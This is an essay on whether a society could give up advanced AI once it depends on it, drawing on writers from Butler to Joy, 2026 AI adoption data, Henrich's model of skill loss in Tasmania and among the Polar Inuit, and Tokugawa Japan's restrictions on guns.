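# Could societies give up advanced AI after coming to depend on it?

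## What it would mean to give up advanced AI after depending on it

Relinquishment means deliberately giving up a technology. The word can cover a technology that nobody has built yet, but advanced AI is harder to give up once it is in use. People use it to write, program, search and analyse, and some firms have arranged jobs around it. Whether a society in that position could stop depends on what its people can still do without AI, what they would lose by stopping, and whether those who want to stop can get everyone else to stop too.

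A country could adopt advanced AI now, watch what happens, and reverse later if it goes badly, but this plan depends on how easily the country can reverse. If it can't, its decision to adopt was permanent from the start and deserved the care that people give to permanent decisions. If it can, but reversing gets harder every year, it has a deadline for doing so, and probably nobody knows when that is. Where reversing is easy, there is much less reason to hesitate about adopting.

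### The worry, from Butler to Joy

People worried about depending on machines before there were computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. The letter, which appears in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), applies Darwin's theory to machines. Butler argued that machines develop far faster than animals because their usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for living things, and that people also feed machines, repair them and spend whole working lives tending them. He expected machines to become supreme and to treat humans about as kindly as humans treat horses and dogs. He therefore called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and argued that anyone who called this impossible was admitting that human servitude to machines had already begun.

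Butler was partly joking, and in 1865 he answered himself in the same newspaper. He wrote that machines are extra limbs humans have added to their bodies, and that a people with no tools at all would hardly be human. On this view, a society that can't give up its machines is no more enslaved than a man who can't give up his hands. Butler allows in both pieces that people may be unable to go back, but he treats this as bad only in the first. Whether it is bad seems to depend on whether the machines keep doing what people want, so a society mainly needs a way to give up those that might stop doing so.

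In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), a manifesto signed "FC", Theodore Kaczynski described how such dependence could develop. His bombs killed three people over seventeen years, and the Washington Post printed the manifesto after he threatened to kill again if no newspaper did. In the manifesto's scenario, people let intelligent machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without anyone seizing power or handing it over. Meanwhile, society grows so complex that no human can make the decisions needed to keep it running. By then people can't switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

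That last step is weaker than the ones before it. It depends on people switching everything off at once, with nothing ready to take over. A society that withdrew over twenty years, gave up only some uses, or had kept people practiced at doing the work themselves might suffer heavy losses but survive. That is largely an empirical question, and the passage contains no cases.

Kaczynski's argument reached a wide audience through a book and a magazine article. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted it in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which doesn't reveal who wrote the passage until the next page. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it there and was troubled by it. He reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article in the magazine Wired. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted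 that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

Joy, though, was addressing a different problem. He feared that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves and get out of control. He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon the development of biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 later extended to other countries. But giving up biological weapons removed a military option without disrupting daily life, so we can learn little from it about giving up a technology that people use at work every day.

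Joy's case for refusing early makes sense if a society can't withdraw late, and he warned that people who do the right thing only at the last moment may find they have lost the chance. But this leaves open what a society should do if it has missed the early moment. Such a society would still face a problem Joy described, which is that checking whether others have really given something up gets harder the more the forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. He argued that this problem is worse for commercial technologies than for military ones.

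Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) by distinguishing giving up all technology, as Kaczynski wanted, from giving up whole fields and from what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He thought that bans on whole fields would fail. Nanotechnology, for instance, comes from a trend toward smaller parts across all of engineering, so there is no single project to stop. He thought a ban would drive the work underground to less responsible people, and any country that obeyed it would ruin its own economy. He accepted narrow prohibitions, such as a proposed guideline against building devices that can reproduce themselves in a natural environment. He also agreed with Kaczynski on one point, that the good and bad parts of technology can't be separated. Advanced medicine needs chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy, so nobody can keep the medicine while discarding the rest.

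The philosopher Max More was harsher in his reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), for the Extropy Institute, which promotes the technological enhancement of human beings. More argued that relinquishment can't work, because six billion people will never all agree to it, and that it is wrong, because it denies cures to the sick. He also argued that if only responsible people give up a technology, they disarm themselves and leave it to everyone else. Instead, he recommended absorbing AI into organisations and eventually into human bodies, and thought that the faster people do this, the smaller the risk of a runaway technology.

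Both men were writing about technologies that hardly existed, and their objections mostly get stronger when the technology is already in use. A country that withdraws from working AI loses output it already has, whereas a country following Joy's proposal would have lost only output it hoped for. The patients who lose a treatment are also identifiable people. But More's remedy, absorbing AI as fast as possible, is close to the opposite of keeping a way back. That won't matter if he is right that merging with the machines is safe, but if he is wrong, people will need a way back that his policy has removed.

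### Degrees of withdrawal

Kurzweil's point about scale also applies to AI in use. "Giving up AI" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about whether it is possible often mean different ones.

The mildest form of giving up advanced AI is to keep the systems that exist and build nothing stronger. No user would lose a tool, but it would hurt those who were counting on the next model, including the companies building it and the people it might have helped. This option is the closest to Joy's proposal, and it does nothing about harm from systems that people already have.

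A society could also remove AI from chosen uses, such as courts, weapons or primary schools, and keep using it elsewhere, much as Tokugawa Japan is often said to have done with guns. This is partial withdrawal, a term that also covers retiring the most capable models while keeping weaker ones. It most resembles Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and faces the same difficulty, since a use that looks separate may turn out to support several others.

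Finally, people could go back to working without AI altogether. Butler demanded that people give up machines in general. Kaczynski's claim that turning the machines off would amount to suicide applies in full only to this degree of withdrawal.

### What dependence is, and what withdrawal requires

A society depends on a technology when losing it would cause serious harm because no adequate alternative is ready. Heavy use alone isn't dependence. Butler described the idea in 1863, writing that if every animal in Great Britain except man died, and all contact with foreign countries became impossible at the same moment, the loss of human life would be fearful. His example needs the loss of foreign contact because a country that can import meat and horses is in far less trouble.

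For example, the owner of a town's only bakery might buy a machine that mixes, kneads and shapes the dough, and after some years it might break down for good. If a firm in the next town can lease her another kind of machine by morning, she has a substitute, which is another technology or way of working that does the same job after the first has gone. If she has kept the old bench and has her staff make one batch by hand every week, she has a fallback, which is a way of doing the work without the technology, kept ready while the technology is in use. If she has neither a substitute nor a fallback, the town goes without bread.

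She can still read in her recipe book that she should knead the dough until it is elastic, but a baker learns what that feels like by kneading next to someone who knows. This is tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by doing and by working beside experts, and that writing doesn't fully capture. The owner has lost some of it through lack of practice, which is called skill erosion, but she may get it back in a few weeks. The assistant she hired after buying the machine never had it and needs a teacher, and there may not be one if the owner has retired.

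The bakery may be unable to cope if it loses AI overnight but able to manage with a year's notice. So a claim that a society depends on AI is incomplete unless it includes how quickly the society would lose the AI.

A withdrawal can therefore fail in several ways, and five conditions have to hold for it to succeed:

- People can still do the work, in sufficient numbers and fast enough.
- Where knowledge has disappeared, people can recover it, whether from documents, from old equipment or from holdouts, meaning people and groups who went on working without the technology.
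- The society can afford the transition, which includes retraining, lower output for a time, and whatever harm people suffer before the old methods work again.
- Someone can make the decision and enforce it, against users who profit from AI, and perhaps after AI has weakened the political leverage of the people who want out.
- The technology stays given up, even when a rival keeps it or the memory of why people abandoned it fades.

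These five conditions are fairly independent of one another. Kaczynski's argument concerns skills and cost. More's concerns agreement and rivals, and it would hold even if every worker in the country could do the job by hand. How much each condition matters also depends on the kind of withdrawal. A halt on stronger systems depends on people's skills for almost nothing, since everybody keeps the tools they have, but it requires a great deal of enforcement. A complete return to unaided work requires all five conditions.

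### How far reliance had gone by late 2026

No official statistic measures dependence on AI. The available figures measure use, and they vary considerably with the definition. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), calculated a recent average of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, against 21% to 34% for smaller ones. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures aren't comparable. It changed the wording again in October 2026 because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence" instead.

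Other counts are higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data come from the payments company Ramp and are not a sample of all firms. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

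Surveys of workers show a similar pattern. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. It describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with it by more than half of the people who perform them. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of all employees, and 44% of those in the technology industry, used AI daily in August 2026.

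In May 2026, generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all American work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). As a rough guess, if it vanished, the average worker would need roughly 50 extra minutes in a 40-hour week to do the same work. This would be a nuisance, but nowhere near fatal to society. However, the guess makes withdrawal look easier than it would be, because it relies on workers' own estimates, leaves out work that nobody would attempt without AI, and assumes that people can still do unaided what they now do with help.

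Reliance on AI also varies widely by occupation. The St. Louis Fed's economists found the highest adoption in computing, where about 87% of research scientists used AI for their jobs, as did 85% of security analysts and 82% of network and systems administrators. Among licensed practical nurses, adoption was 10.4%. Security analysts and administrators keep everyone else's computers running, so trouble in those two jobs would disrupt work in many others.

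AI companies may depend on AI the most. In the undated report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. These are the company's own claims, and code volume is a poor measure of progress. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to design, train and debug its successors as a major factor in his laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Giving up advanced AI would require these companies' cooperation most, yet they would probably be among the organisations that lose the most working capacity.

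Reliance is also likely to deepen. Economists at the St. Louis Fed found that workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. The economists expect its use to grow as more people gain experience. An estimate of the cost of withdrawal based on 2026 figures will soon be out of date, and most likely too low.

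## Tasmania and the Polar Inuit: techniques lost in small, isolated populations

A society can return to an old way of working only if somebody still knows how to do it, or can find out. Anthropologists who study the loss of skills often start with Tasmania, whose people spent about 10,000 years without outside contact. They also cite the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who lost the kayak and the bow and later got them back. Together, these cases show what can happen to a skill when few people practise it, and how a lost skill can come back. Neither is an example of relinquishment, because as far as we know neither group gave anything up as a deliberate policy.

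### What the Tasmanians stopped making

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago over a land bridge from Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea rose over the bridge and left a strait about 200 km wide. The archaeologist Rhys Jones excavated Tasmanian shell middens (heaps of discarded shells and bones) in the 1960s and noticed that fish bones and bone points stop appearing after about 3,500 years ago. He later suggested that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to fish, and had lost many of their tools, because their population was small and isolated.

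In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich expanded the list and proposed a mechanism. By his account, the Tasmanians had lost, or had never developed, bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishhooks, fishing spears, barbed spears, fish traps, nets, spear-throwers, boomerangs and hafted tools (tools with a separate handle). For much of the list, nobody can tell whether the Tasmanians lost the technique or never had it. Only the losses are relevant to whether a society can go back to something it used to do. Henrich argues that both would be equally puzzling for people living on a cool coast, which may be right for his purposes.

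The loss of bone tools is the best documented. The tools appear at several Tasmanian sites, going back at least 18,000 years. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago there are none. European observers tried to record everything the Tasmanians made, and never mentioned a bone tool.

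The evidence that Tasmanians lost the ability to make warm clothing is indirect. Wear marks on some of the old bone tools suggest that people used them to make clothes, and the Tasmanians' ancestors presumably wore something warm during the last ice age. Europeans found the Tasmanians wearing wallaby skins slung over their shoulders, with grease and ochre on their bare skin, while people across the strait had snug possum-skin cloaks.

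Fishing is the most disputed of the lost techniques. Fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, but fish bones disappear from sites across the island by 3,800 years ago. Early visitors described Tasmanians who were disgusted when offered fish. However, *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) cites historical records suggesting that at least some Tasmanians ate fish when Europeans arrived. It also cites an argument that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case they aren't evidence of fishing. Henrich replies that seal bones keep appearing until European contact, long after fish bones disappear.

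The main evidence that Tasmanians lost nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs is that mainland Australians had them and Tasmanians didn't. Henrich himself mentions a later investigation that casts serious doubt on an older claim that the Tasmanians couldn't make fire. Meanwhile, Tasmanian stone tools improved, becoming smaller and finer, and people brought the stone for them from further away.

Claims about how simple Tasmanian technology was have done harm. Nineteenth-century Europeans ranked the Tasmanians at the bottom of humanity because they had few tools, and the ranking helped colonists present the destruction of Tasmanian society as natural. Many writers then wrongly declared the Tasmanians extinct. Their descendants still live in Tasmania, where about 30,000 people identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Jones wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind",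 but Henrich rejects that description and assumes in his model that the Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else.

### Henrich's model

Henrich's explanation depends on how many people are trying to learn a skill. *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich 2006), a reply to one of his critics, illustrates this with archery. Suppose a grandmaster who scores 150 on a test trains 1,000 novices, and most of them end up scoring between 20 and 40. The best novice then becomes the grandmaster and trains the next class. Over time, archery improves if the best novice outscores the old grandmaster and declines if nobody does. Somebody probably will in a class of 1,000, but almost certainly not in a class of ten.

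The model describes each skill with two numbers. The first, *a*, is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher. In the example it is 120 points, because the typical novice scores 30. The second, *b*, measures how widely results scatter through luck, error and experiment, and Henrich sets it at 20 points. He assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Two properties of this curve do all the work:

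- Its average lies 0.577*b* above its peak.
- If *N* people each draw a result from it, the best of them will on average lie *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Now let the peak of the present generation's skill be at *m*. The average is then *m* + 0.577*b*, and the best person is expected to be at *m* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*). Everyone in the next generation copies that person and typically falls short by *a*, so the new peak is at *m* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) − *a*. The new average is again 0.577*b* above the new peak. Subtracting the old average from the new one leaves:

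change in average skill per generation = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term lowers skill and the second raises it. With 1,000 archers, the best student should score about 180, and the class average rises by about 30 points each round. With ten, the best student should score about 88, and the average falls by about 62 points in one round.

Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel. That happens when ln *N* equals *a*/*b* − 0.577, so the critical number of learners is *e* raised to the power (*a*/*b* − 0.577). Mesoudi, in *Model 9*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, works through the same algebra and gets matching results from a computer simulation. The ratio *a*/*b* serves as a measure of how hard a skill is to pass on, and small differences in it matter a great deal. Each extra unit multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. In this table, the changes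 in skill are in multiples of *b*:

| Difficulty (*a*/*b*) | Learners needed to keep the skill steady | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 600 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| 8 | about 1,700 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | about 4,500 | +0.1 | −1.5 |

Jones estimated that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. This number can't be compared directly with the thresholds in the table, because *N* counts only the people learning a particular skill. Henrich leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which reduces the 4,000 to 1,000 learners, or 800 if older people had stopped picking up new practices. With that many learners, skills below a difficulty of roughly 7.3 to 7.5 would keep improving and harder ones would decline, which could explain why stone tools got better while other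 things disappeared. Before the sea rose, learners in Tasmania had belonged to a network that reached into southern Australia.

The result holds even if some people learn only from their parents instead of seeking out the best craftsman. Skills then improve or decline more slowly, but the critical number stays the same.

In the model, a lost technique also tends to stay lost if the population is still too small to maintain it. A gifted Tasmanian might well have invented a good fishing net. But if too few people learned from her, their nets would have been worse than hers, the next generation's worse again, and the technique would have disappeared before leaving anything for archaeologists to find.

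Nobody knows *a* or *b* for any Tasmanian tool, though Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. Without such estimates, anyone can fit the model to almost any list of losses by saying that whatever disappeared must have been hard to learn.

### The critics

Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that the Tasmanians had tools good enough for their needs and hadn't suffered a harmful loss. In his view, people consider how long a skill takes to learn, and they usually drop one because they have changed how they get food or changed their other tools, rather than because they have run out of experts to copy.

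Henrich answers mainly by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. It is colder than Tasmania, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn robes and proper canoe paddles. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. If the Tasmanian environment made these items useless, it is hard to see why people in a similar but harsher place found them worth making.

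In his 2006 reply, Henrich also tried to measure the gap. For each of about twenty foraging peoples, he took the most complex tool in each of four categories and added up the parts. Tasmania scored 7, compared with the 27.4 expected from its climate. In his own analysis, Read had raised Tasmania's effective temperature, a measure of the sun's warmth over the year, from 12.62 to 19.12. Henrich pointed out that the higher figure would make Tasmania a tropical island.

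Henrich then asked how a Tasmanian could know that boomerangs weren't worth the trouble when nobody on the island used them. People find out how much effort a skill takes by learning it, or by watching others who have. This seems right, and it also means that people who have never done their job without a machine will have a poor idea of how hard that would be.

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues disputed the case on several grounds. Henrich's claim that mainland Australians had hundreds of tools that the Tasmanians lacked came from Jones, who had compared the Tasmanians with a rough total for several mainland peoples combined. Researchers have systematic counts of food-getting tools for only five Aboriginal peoples, including the Tasmanians, who had 11. The other four had between 11 and 16.

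The critics' case is weaker when the parts in those tools are counted. Tasmanian tools had 15 parts in total and Tiwi tools had 14, while those of the other three peoples had 32, 42 and 63. That is two to four times as many, which looks like quite a big difference, though Collard and colleagues don't see one. The Tiwi also lived on islands, off Australia's north coast, and had little contact with the mainland. The people of Groote Eylandt, another northern island, kept up contact, and their tools had 32 parts. This is what Henrich would expect, although five peoples are too few to settle the question.

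The critics' argument about bone points is much more damaging to Henrich's model. Bone points are the only tools that the Tasmanians definitely stopped making after the sea rose, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. In Henrich's model, a population too small to keep up a simple skill should have lost the difficult ones first. More likely, people stopped needing bone points, perhaps because they stopped making the clothes that the points were for. But no one has convincingly explained why they would have stopped making those clothes.

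Collard and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for how complex people's tools are. Only two supported population size, and both were about food-producing societies. One of these, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), covered 40 farming and herding groups. The other six studies were about hunter-gatherers and found no such effect. Most of them found that people make more complex tools where the environment makes failing to find food more likely.

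Defenders of the model reply that the headcounts in these studies don't measure how many people share a group's know-how, because most hunter-gatherers trade and marry with their neighbours. Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, add that population size only limits how complex a group's technology can become, and a group may have no reason to approach that limit. This defence is fair, but the theory becomes much harder to test if simple tools in a large population no longer count against it.

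Another objection to Henrich's model is that its learners' results depend on luck, whereas real people improve with practice. A shrinking population could therefore keep a skill by practicing it more. Deliberately keeping certain groups in practice relies on the same idea.

### Evidence from islands and laboratories

Islands are better than continents for testing the theory because researchers can estimate how much contact each population had with others. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the tools that ten Pacific peoples used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, with more parts per tool, even after accounting for the risk of food shortage and how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each people. With only ten cases, the result is open to dispute. Read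 disagrees here too, arguing in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that the Pacific data don't support Henrich's model.

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues ran an experiment that varied group size, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. They put 366 male college students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, showed them how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net on a computer, and tracked how well their tools worked over time. Larger groups were less likely to see their tools get worse and more likely to improve them. They were also more likely to keep making several types of tool.

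Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The two analyses reached opposite conclusions, so the result probably depends heavily on the measure of success, and the experiment is weaker support than it first appears.

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes experiments from 2014 in which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had each "generation" of participants teach the next to edit images or tie complicated knots. In some chains each generation was one novice who could learn from one predecessor, and in others it was five novices who could each learn from five predecessors. Techniques were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve in the chains of five.

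Knot tying is a fairly good stand-in for a craft, since it is easy to get slightly wrong and hard to work out alone. But novices in the larger chains could combine what they learned from several people, whereas in Henrich's model each learner copies one master. So the experiment supports the broad idea that skills are harder to preserve with few teachers, but it doesn't really test his equation.

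Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research teams, that found a benefit from larger groups, and cite two that may contradict them. In one of these two, people made paper aeroplanes after watching one, two or four predecessors, and the planes flew further over time only when people watched a single predecessor. Participants had to spend a minute and a half watching each predecessor, however good or bad, so they couldn't choose whom to learn from. The result may show only that extra predecessors don't help when learners can't ignore the bad ones.

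The Tasmanians stopped making bone points, and perhaps warm clothing, but nobody has shown that they stopped because there were too few of them. The evidence is stronger for the general idea that small populations lose skills more easily. In most of the experiments, skills lasted less well when few people passed them on, and small Pacific populations had simpler fishing gear. Nobody knows how large this effect is for real crafts, or how often it matters more than whether people need and practise a skill.

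### How the Polar Inuit got their kayaks back

The Polar Inuit, who call themselves Inughuit, are a clearer example of loss. Their ancestors certainly had kayaks and bows, and both would have been useful to them. In the early nineteenth century, perhaps 200 Inughuit lived in the far north-west of Greenland, without regular contact with anyone else. By the middle of the century they had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (pronged fishing spears). They hunted from the ice and the shore and netted seabirds, but without kayaks they couldn't chase animals in open water.

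The usual explanation is an epidemic that killed many of the older people, who knew how to make these things. Their families are said to have buried their belongings with them, so the survivors would have lost both their teachers and the objects they might have copied. Most accounts put the epidemic in the 1820s, but the British explorer John Ross found the Polar Inuit already without boats in 1818. Either the epidemic came earlier or they had lost the kayak for another reason, such as a shortage of driftwood or a run of cold years with little open water.

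In the early 1860s a small party of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, reached the Polar Inuit after migrating for several years under a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq. The newcomers knew how to make and use kayaks, bows and fish spears. They lived among the Polar Inuit for some years, some of them married there, and the Polar Inuit took up all three again.

The Polar Inuit went without kayaks for at least forty years, and in that time nobody managed to reinvent them. Once migrants who still had the skill arrived and taught them, they recovered it within years. The migrants served as holdouts only by chance. They happened to live elsewhere and then move to the area, and nobody had kept them in practice for this purpose.

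Other recoveries were less complete. Henrich cites fieldwork by the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers in the Banks Islands, now part of Vanuatu, where people had lost the ability to make canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island were beginning to relearn it, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and couldn't travel beyond the local islands. On the neighbouring Torres Islands, whose first settlers must have come in seaworthy canoes, people were still using flimsy bamboo craft in the early twentieth century. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is thin, but these islanders had an obvious use for good canoes and plenty of material to build them.

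Records can sometimes take the place of teachers. Rex Greeno, an Aboriginal Tasmanian canoe maker, built a 4.7-metre bark canoe from early historical descriptions. He could work from drawings that French explorers had made of such canoes in 1802, while the Polar Inuit had no drawings of kayaks.

### How far the comparison goes

A country that relies on AI would be in a different position from either people. The Polar Inuit still needed kayaks after they lost them, whereas workers who use AI may stop practising a skill because they don't need it while the AI works. This makes Read's account of Tasmania a closer parallel than Henrich's. If the Tasmanians dropped bone points because they had no more use for them, they were like office workers who stop doing a task once software can do it. Henrich's model becomes relevant later, when the need comes back and few people are left to learn from.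 Mathematical models of AI adoption deal with the earlier step, in which people decide whether to keep working without AI.

Losing a skill to AI would also probably be faster than the loss of bone tools in Tasmania, which took thousands of years, but slower than in an epidemic, which can kill a craft's experts in one season. This is because the people who learned the work before AI will retire over a few decades. Until then, most of them could still teach it, although they may be out of practice.

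Modern societies also have writing, film, schools and old equipment to take apart. In Henrich's terms, these reduce *a*, the amount by which learners fall short of their teacher. Lowering the difficulty of a skill from 9 to 7, for example, cuts the number of learners it needs from about 4,500 to about 600. A manual helps much less when the skill is mostly tacit, and it helps only if somebody wrote it while people could still do the work.

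A large population offers only limited protection, because *N* is the number of people who learn a particular skill from one another. A country of 100 million may have only a few hundred people who can do some specialised job. If most of them start to use AI for it, the number who learn to do it unaided could fall to a few dozen even as the country's population grows. Trainees matter most, because a firm that stops hiring them immediately has no new learners, even though its experienced staff may stay good at the job for years.

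Because *N* enters the formula through a logarithm, some skills could lose most of their learners without declining. Halving the number of learners reduces a skill's gain per generation by only about 0.7*b*, so a skill well above its threshold will keep improving, while one just above it will start to decline. Nobody has measured these thresholds for modern occupations, so a country couldn't tell in advance which of its skills are close to their thresholds. It could at least count how many people in each occupation are still learning to do the work without AI.

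## Tokugawa Japan: how far guns were given up

Neither the Tasmanians nor the Polar Inuit gave anything up on purpose. Writers looking for a society that did usually cite Japan under the Tokugawa, the family of shoguns (military rulers) who governed it from 1603 to 1867. Japan's withdrawal from guns was milder than in the popular version, most of which historians of Japan have rejected. In that version, the Japanese took up guns in the sixteenth century, fought huge battles with them, and then chose to go back to swords for more than two hundred years. If it were true, it would be strong evidence that a society can give up a technology it already uses heavily.

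### Perrin's story

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Watt's review, *A Giant Step Back* (1979), the book begins in 1543, when two Portuguese sailors arrived with the first matchlocks (guns set off by a smouldering cord) seen in Japan. A nobleman bought both, and Japanese smiths were soon making excellent copies. By 1575 one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle, and twenty years later the Japanese landed 40,000 gunners in Korea. Historians now think the 1575 army had fewer guns, but they agree that guns spread very fast.

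According to Perrin, the Japanese began to give up guns in 1603. The samurai had spent their careers mastering the sword, and they hated facing peasants who could kill them after a little training with a gun. The government therefore took control of gunmaking and allowed very few guns to be made, and people gradually stopped using them. This lasted until an American naval squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853.

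An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists other reasons Perrin gave for Japan's turn away from guns. He argued that the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had damaged, that foreigners already thought Japan too strong to invade, and that many Japanese despised a Western culture they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce. Perrin hoped the example would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. The essay calls his reasons incomplete but defends his main claim, and it criticizes Japanese specialists for dismissing the book over minor errors.

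Watt accepted Perrin's history but thought that what happened in a closed feudal country during a long peace can't show that people can control technology in general. Perrin got many of the facts wrong, but this would be a good objection even if he had got them right.

### What the sword hunt collected

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was unifying Japan after more than a century of civil war, issued an order that became known as the sword hunt. Its first article told peasants to hand over their swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns and other weapons. The second article mentioned only swords and short swords, and officials mostly went after those. Hideyoshi mainly wanted to separate warriors from everyone else, so that a man wearing two swords was recognisably a samurai. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) brings together Japanese historians' findings on this order and later ones.

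The surviving lists fit this reading. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites one from Kaga province, where officials took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but apparently no guns. Another, from Senboku in 1590, has 2,980 blades and 26 guns. The villagers may have had few guns then, or the officials may not have known about them. Either way, the sword hunt did little to remove guns from Japan.

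### Guns in the villages

Under the Tokugawa, an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation. Most were left over from the civil wars, and a large share belonged to villagers. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain, the territory of one lord, had more than 1,000 guns, while the lord's warriors had 200. Villagers in parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

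Farmers needed guns because boar, deer and monkeys ate their crops. Officials sorted village guns by purpose: scaring animals, hunting and, much more rarely, self-defence. Farmers were supposed to fire the scaring guns without bullets. These guns nominally belonged to the lord, who lent them for a season or a year with a licence on a wooden plaque. Hunters usually owned their guns. The historian David Howell, one of the few Western scholars to rebut Perrin, describes the village gun as a farm tool, and most villagers seem to have treated it as one.

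The village did most of the supervision. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but the village judged him selfish and gave it to someone it trusted more. Villagers also sealed guns that nobody was using, and they had to tell the domain before repairing or replacing a gun.

But the same counts also contain evidence for Perrin's side. In Matsumoto, inspectors looked at 1,040 guns, listed 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, and confiscated the other 500. In Kishū they listed 6,994 and confiscated 8,013, and in Owari they listed 2,780 and confiscated 3,080. Officials in all three domains therefore took roughly half the guns they found. Some of these may have gone back to farmers on loan, since lords lent guns out. Still, a government that could collect 8,000 guns in one domain had real power over who owned them, and it mostly used this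 power to license guns instead of abolishing them.

### Why rebels rarely fired

It is surprising that villagers with so many guns hardly ever shot at their rulers. The main exception was the Shimabara and Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, when an estimated 14,000 peasants rose against their lords and both sides used firearms. Afterwards, the lord of the Karatsu domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. The shogunate (the shogun's government) then removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his replacement gave the guns back. The shogunate let this happen, which suggests that it was not determined to rid the country of guns.

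In later protests, peasants sometimes fired guns as signals but rarely at people. One reason was fear of the shogunate, which in 1610 had forbidden peasants to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water and threatened to wipe out any village that did. Another was that peasants usually wanted a lower tax and expected to go on living under the same lord. The lords also held back, partly because the shogunate restricted their use of guns against peasants and partly because a lord who shot his own villagers lost his standing among them.

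Here people gave up one use of guns while keeping guns at home. This restraint lasted about two centuries, but it depended on each side expecting the other to refrain, and on a government above both that could punish whoever broke the rule.

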